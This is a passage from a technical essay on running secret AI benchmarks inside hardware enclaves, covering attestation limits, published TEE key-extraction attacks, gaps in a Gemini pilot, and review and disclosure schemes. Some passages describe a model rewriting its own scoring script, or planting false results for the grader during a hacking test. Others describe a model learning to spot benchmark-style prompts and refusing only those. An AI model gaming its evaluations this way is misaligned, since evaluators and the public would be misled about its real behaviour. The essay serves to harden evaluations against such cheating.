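The same arithmetic can correct a score from synthetic records, but only if each real record in the sample has its own synthetic counterpart, such as a rewritten version of the same clinical note. If the two sets are unrelated, the synthetic score adds only noise, so the evaluator should report only the score on the real records.

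### Small live checks when pairing is unsafe

Some tasks can't be run in pairs. Nobody should ask an agent to pay a real fraudulent invoice to see whether it will, and a hospital may not let an outsider read the records that a live run would touch. The evaluator and the company can still learn something from the live system if they go slowly. OpenAI did this with Astra inside the company: it began with a period of restricted use, and its monitors page people who can stop the work. For the agent that handles invoices and email, a check could go like this:

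1. Record the hash of the weights and the current instructions, filters and tools. Agree in writing which events will stop the check, and name someone on duty who can stop it.
2. Let the agent read live tasks and propose actions, but have software hold the actions back while staff do the work as usual. This can't show how the agent reacts to the results of its own actions.
3. Add bait that can do no harm. The company might plant an invoice from a fictitious supplier whose bank account it controls, so a wrong payment comes straight back.
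4. Let the agent carry out a few hundred tasks that staff can undo, such as payments under $50 to known suppliers, with a delay before any money moves.
5. Have company staff review the runs against the evaluator's written rules, so that the records stay where they are and only counts leave. Someone independent who may lawfully read the records should repeat part of the review, since the staff may prefer a good result.
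6. Widen the limits only after a number of clean runs fixed in advance. Three hundred runs without a failure put the rate on such tasks below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

The reviewers should read a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed as well as all those it flagged. Suppose the agent completes 2,000 runs, the monitor flags 50, and the reviewers find 12 real failures among them. Counting only these gives 0.6%. The reviewers then read 300 of the other 1,950 runs and find one more failure. Each of those 300 stands for 6.5 runs, so the estimate becomes

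$$\frac{12 + 6.5}{2{,}000} \approx 0.9\%.$$

One failure in 300 is weak evidence, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.1%. Reviewers can find more failures for the same effort by reading a larger share of the runs where something seems to have gone wrong. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of its rules for model behaviour. If reviewers read twice as large a share of those runs as of the others, each failure they find there should count half as much in the estimate.

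## What the evaluator still cannot verify

An evaluator can check the attestation, match the live service to the tested weights and confirm the score with a sample of live runs, but must still take a good deal on trust. What remains unverified concerns the chips, which nobody outside their makers can fully inspect, the software around the model, and what the score means. The meaning of the score is the hardest of these to settle.

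### The chip makers and their keys

Every attestation depends on a secret inside the chip and a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. An evaluator can't tell whether the manufacturer guards its certification keys well. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, points out that chip makers exclude attacks by themselves or their supply chain from their enclaves' security guarantees. The exclusion also covers attacks by a state that can coerce a supplier. When the paper was published, no enclave of this kind had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying security products, and the scheme had no standard for them.

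GPUs are harder still to examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, studies the confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100, the GPU used in the Gemini pilot. NVIDIA has published some of its driver code, but it keeps most of the relevant firmware secret and documents few of the security components. The researchers therefore had to work out much of the design from patents and from watching the drivers run.

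Researchers traced six routes by which data moves between the main processor and the GPU. On the command route, the system encrypted the contents but left most of the accompanying labels readable, so a hostile operator could follow some of the GPU's activity and perhaps interfere with the order of commands. On another route, the time a transfer took revealed something about its size. These leaks are far from revealing a prompt, but the researchers had to rate the security of the CUDA route, which carries the weights and the user's data, as unknown because the software is closed. They also found 1,042 control fields that the machine's operator could still read in confidential mode, and asked NVIDIA what they are for.

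Larger models add another gap. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell machines, several GPUs share a network of fast links. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can confirm the GPUs are in confidential mode but can't yet get an attestation of the software that manages those links or of the routes it sets up.

### Attacks published since late 2025

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced that they had extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the second-hand equipment at under $1,000, while earlier work had cited about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), control of its operating system. Schneier describes a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation,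 and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes.

With a stolen key, the team could produce valid Intel attestations for machines that had no protection. Without breaking the GPU, they could also run AI software unprotected and still pass NVIDIA's checks by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own (The Hacker News, 2025). On AMD's latest server chips, they recovered signing keys from software running inside an enclave.

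Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both say that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of their products. AMD plans no fix, and Intel has indicated that an update can't repair the processors already in use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware is not realistic. AMD also declined to fix a separate physical attack, described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. But a company may still patch a flaw it considers out of scope. In December 2025, as an extra precaution, AMD began patching another flaw that requires physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

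In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. This is in one way more worrying than a physical attack, because the attacker never has to touch the machine. The attacker needs complete control of the server and its firmware, which a cloud operator has, but no special equipment. Whoever holds the secret can sign a valid attestation for any firmware version. An evaluator who refuses machines with old firmware relies on the chip to report its version correctly, so this check no longer works on Milan.

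AMD told Shen and Qin that it saw no need to act, because their attack depends on a flaw that was already public. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021. The mitigation is in newer firmware, though, and this attacker can reinstall the old version. An evaluator can avoid the problem by refusing Milan processors. The Gemini pilot used an Intel chip, so this attack doesn't affect it, but TEE.fail is relevant because it broke TDX, the Intel technology that protected the pilot's prompts.

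### Why a valid signature can't reveal a stolen key

To check an attestation, the evaluator feeds three things into a verification function: the chip's public key $pk$, the report $m$ and the signature $\sigma$. The check

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,\, m,\, \sigma) = \text{true}$$

succeeds if someone made $\sigma$ with the matching private key. Nothing in the three inputs depends on who held that key, or on whether it was still inside the chip. A thief with a copy makes signatures exactly as good as the chip's own.

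The other safeguards in the report fail along with it. The thief can sign the evaluator's fresh nonce, copy in the software measurements the evaluator expects, and insert their own public key so that the evaluator encrypts the prompts for the thief to read. In one TEE.fail demonstration, the forged report contained nonsensical software measurements and still passed Intel's signature check at the highest trust level. An evaluator who compared the measurements with the expected ones would have rejected that report, but a real thief would have filled in the right ones.

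A chip maker can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft. Adding new software on top of the attestation doesn't remove this limit. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the same limit in a standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 for unlocking encrypted weights only on approved hardware.

The parties can restrict who has the chance to steal a key. Chuang and colleagues suggest confirming that the machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only listed processors known to be in one. *TEE Anchor* also says that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. This protects Google's weights well, since an evaluator's staff would be unlikely to get into a Google data centre and tamper with the hardware. It protects the evaluator's prompts much less, because the guards work for Google.

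TEE.fail implies that a cloud company with physical access may be able to break an enclave without the chip maker's help. In the pilot, the cloud company also owned the model. An evaluator who fears deliberate theft should therefore ask to use a cloud that neither side owns.

### Whether enclaves are still worth using

On 1 October 2025, four weeks before TEE.fail became public, ANSSI called confidential computing "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advised users who distrust their cloud provider to switch providers or run their own machines in a building they control.

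ANSSI's reasons go beyond physical attacks. Software in an enclave has to treat every signal from the host machine as a possible attack, whereas an ordinary operating system trusts its hardware. Chip makers don't claim to stop some techniques that infer secrets from a program's patterns of memory use. ANSSI also found that no current cloud lets customers verify all the software that starts a confidential virtual machine, because the cloud company supplies the first part and often won't let customers examine or replace it. In ANSSI's view, researchers have regularly bypassed these protections in the ten years they have existed.

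In the same paper, ANSSI still recommends turning the protection on wherever it is available, because it makes several kinds of attack harder, including direct reading of memory by an administrator. For a benchmark, the relevant comparison is with an ordinary API, where prompts arrive in plain text and one badly configured log is enough to leak them. Taking prompts from an enclave requires skilled people to deliberately attack their own company's machines just to get a list of test questions.

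The defenders' argument is stronger for most benchmarks, because contamination can be accidental and an enclave protects well against carelessness. ANSSI's advice is safer to follow when the prompts would be valuable to a government or a criminal. A test that contains details of a nuclear weapon should run on dedicated hardware under guard, regardless of the attestation result.

### What the Gemini pilot left unchecked

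Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their pilot fell short of the full design. For the prompts, the most important gap is that no outsider inspected part of Google's inference code or checked it against the allow-list. The attestation covered the software that ran Gemini, but a hash of unread code only identifies the file. The hidden code could have saved the prompts or given test questions special treatment, and outsiders could not have told from the attestation. There is no sign that it did either. Accepting this gap was reasonable for a first trial, but it would be a poor choice for a benchmark that has to last for years.

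A future test could protect the prompts by confining the hidden code instead of inspecting it. Open-source software that the evaluator has read would block the code's access to the network and the disk, leaving it only a single connection to the test program. Google's model server communicated through a channel inside the machine, but that doesn't prove that every other channel was blocked. Confined code could also still treat test questions differently from other questions.

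Google's operating system lacked the reproducible builds that the full design calls for. Its source code is open, the expected hashes are public, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can reproduce it. AVERI could confirm that the machine had loaded the official version, but couldn't independently confirm that this version came from the published source.

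Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, whereas the full design has each participant verify it. An error or a dishonest change in those services could have hidden a fault in the machine. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google and say they will return to it in future work. This gap is probably the most urgent to close, because an evaluator with an independent verifier would at least know which software it was trusting.

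### Would tampering stop the machine?

Trask and colleagues speculate that the machine would halt if a model tampered with its weights or test environment. This safeguard would be valuable in a test of hacking skill, but standard attestation doesn't provide it.

Suppose an enclave starts at 10:00 and hashes each layer of software as it loads. The evaluator checks the attestation at 10:05, and both sides send in their secrets. At 10:40 the model rewrites the script that records its score. A second attestation at 10:45 would contain a new nonce but the same software measurements, because the hashes date from 10:00. Asad and Grunseid define attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. ANSSI adds that an enclave can take on more memory after starting, and that the attestation doesn't include the contents of that memory. Trask and colleagues also warn against remote logins,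 which suggests that some changes don't halt the machine.

Even if the hash did change, it wouldn't stop anything unless a person or program compared it with the expected value and acted on the difference. Before the run, a key service can do this by refusing to release the weights. By 10:45 the weights and prompts are already inside, so it is too late to withhold them.

Engineers could build something closer to what Trask and colleagues imagine. The operating system can keep programs on a read-only disk and check each block's hash when reading it. A monitor outside the model's reach can also rehash the weights every few minutes and shut the enclave down if they have changed. These measures work only for files that shouldn't change. An agent in a hacking test needs a place to write files and run programs, and it might cheat there by leaving a false result where the grading script would read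 the real one. Every protected hash would still match. The evaluator therefore has to keep the grader on a separate system and read the transcripts, as it would without an enclave.

### What a sealed score can mean

A perfect enclave would prove that the model's owner didn't receive the prompts during the run, but it would give no evidence about what the model had been trained on before. The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. A developer can still train a model on thousands of similar requests without seeing any prompt in that set.

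For a refusal test, such training may be what the developer should do. It becomes a problem if the model has learned to recognise the style of a safety benchmark and refuses only requests written in that style. An evaluator can test for this by having different people rewrite a sample of the prompts as emails, jokes or questions in another language. If the refusal rate drops sharply, the original score overstated how often the model would refuse such requests from real users.

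Graders can also favour a model even when no test prompts have leaked. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) worried about companies that both sell training data to developers and run secret benchmarks. If the same people write the training answers and grade the test, a model trained on their work has already learned what they like.

Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to imitate two such companies. They trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 instructions and another on Claude's answers, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies on 805 new questions. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude chose that same copy 39.1% of the time. Changing the judge moved the result by nearly 12 points. The experiment can't show which judge was biased, because both bias figures it reports come from the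 same gap of 93 votes. The judges were also language models, and people might behave differently. The result is still a good reason to ask whether the suppliers of a secret benchmark have sold training data to the company under test.

Secrecy makes it harder for readers to judge whether a test's prompts measure what they are meant to measure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), calls this property construct validity. For example, if nearly every request in a test of willingness to help with cyberattacks contains the word "malware", a model that refuses any request containing that word would score very well but still help a criminal who avoided it.

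When prompts are too sensitive to release, ISED recommends describing how the evaluator created and validated them, and giving outsiders enough supporting data, perhaps with some synthetic examples, to assess the result. It also recommends reporting a confidence interval with nearly every score.

Attestation also cannot show that the owner supplied the right model. Trask and colleagues list the software layers that the enclave hashes, from the firmware to the application, and the list does not include the weights. Google streamed the weights in as the enclave started. A hash of them would have established which model was tested, but not whether Google had a more relevant version.

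A test for dangerous abilities needs the strongest version without safeguards, and a refusal test needs the version customers use. An owner could do well on both by supplying a weak, cautious model instead. The evaluator can ask for a signed list of the versions in use inside the company and the owner's reason for choosing the one it supplied. This still relies on the owner's honesty, but it makes a named person responsible for a false answer.

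### The owner's side

A secret test can also be unfair to the company that takes it. Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot refused 93% of harmful requests, when a government contract requires 95%. The company can't check whether the requests were harmful or whether the grader misread the answers. It also can't fix the failures, because it doesn't know what they were. This is a serious complaint because even public test software contains bugs, and people usually find them by looking at individual answers.

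Showing the company every failed prompt would inflate later scores. Say the model fails 50 of 1,000 prompts, and the evaluator discloses those 50 and keeps using the other 950. The same model would now score close to 100%, because it passed all the remaining prompts the first time. It would be better to disclose 200 prompts chosen at random. About ten of them would be failures, the company would see what counts as a pass, and the other 800 would still give a score near 95%. The evaluator could then write 200 new prompts to replace those it disclosed.

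If even that would reveal too much, the evaluator can describe the weakness in words, such as "gives instructions when the request looks like homework", and write a few new examples. AVERI's confidential report to Google may have served a similar purpose.

### Third-party review and delayed disclosure

With an outside reviewer, the company can contest its score without seeing the prompts. The two sides choose the reviewer before the run and agree on who pays. The company then sends its objections, for example that the grader may have counted partial refusals as failures, and the reviewer checks them against the model's answers. ISED already distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, what they can share with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and what a developer needs to fix its model.

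The company will naturally want the reviewer to look at the failures, but the reviewer has to check some passes too. In the example, the chatbot failed 70 of 1,000 prompts. Suppose the reviewer rereads those 70 answers and decides that 21 were proper refusals. That leaves 49 failures, and the score rises to 95.1%, enough for the contract. The reviewer then rereads 200 of the 930 answers marked as refusals, chosen at random, and finds two that gave real help. Those two bring the failures to 51, and the chatbot misses the target again. If the unread answers contain errors at the same rate, the best estimate is

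$$1 - \frac{49 + 930 \times \frac{2}{200}}{1{,}000} \approx 94.2\%.$$

A reviewer who saw only the failures would have approved a model that doesn't meet the requirement.

Review costs money and exposes the prompts to more people. The reviewer also needs to be independent of both sides. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties to developers, and reviewers should do the same. The account of the Gemini pilot has authors from Google, AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. That is normal for a joint experiment, but it means the people who ran the pilot also described its weaknesses.

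Delayed disclosure lets everyone else check the evaluator later. Before the run, the evaluator publishes a commitment to each prompt,

$$c_i = H(p_i \,\|\, s_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the prompt, $s_i$ is a random string and $H$ is the hash function. The random string prevents outsiders from identifying a prompt by hashing guesses. When the evaluator retires the benchmark, it releases the prompts and the random strings, and anyone can recompute the commitments. They would not match if the evaluator had quietly replaced a bad prompt with a better one. Separate commitments also help in a dispute, because the evaluator can reveal one prompt and prove that it was on the list while keeping the others secret.

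The main weakness of disclosing a benchmark only after its retirement is the delay. A company that lost a contract in 2026 gains little from learning in 2028 that the grading was wrong. Evaluators should also never publish some prompts, including detailed questions about weapons, so a cleared reviewer is the only practical check on those. ISED adds that developers can use whatever an evaluator publishes to generate new training data, and recommends withholding a large part of any test set still in use. Review during the test and disclosure after retirement work best together.

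### A reporting checklist

A report on a sealed test should give the basis for each claim separately. The entries in the table describe AVERI's test of Gemini. "Proved by attestation" means that a hardware signature supports the claim, provided nobody has stolen the keys. "Checked" means that a named party examined the evidence, and "on trust" means that the reader has only somebody's word.

| Claim | Status | Basis in the Gemini pilot |
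|---|---|---|
| The processor and GPU were in confidential mode | Proved by attestation | Signed evidence from the hardware |
| The enclave loaded the listed software | Proved by attestation | Hashes taken as each layer loaded |
| The attestation was genuine | Checked by Google | Google's services signed and verified it |
| Nobody had stolen a key or tampered with the machine | On trust | Intel, NVIDIA and Google's physical security |
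| The operating system matched its published source | On trust | Public source and a validated build process, but no independent rebuild |
| The hidden code did not copy or save the prompts | On trust | Google's word, which AVERI knowingly accepted |
| The software stayed unchanged during the run | On trust | No published evidence of repeated hashing |
| The weights were those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On trust | Google supplied them |
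| This was the most relevant version to test | On trust | No published comparison with other versions |
| No model had processed the prompts before | On trust | MLCommons' reserve set and its agreements with suppliers |
| The training data contained nothing similar | On trust | No published check |
| The prompts measured the intended hazards | On trust | MLCommons working groups, with AVERI members, defined the hazards |
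| The grading was correct | Checked by AVERI | Its staff graded the answers, with no second grader named |

Two of these entries would be easy to improve. Google could have the enclave hash the weights and include the result in the attestation, and AVERI could ask another organisation to regrade a random sample of the answers. Having someone other than Google verify the attestation would take more engineering, but it would strengthen the first two rows as well as the third.
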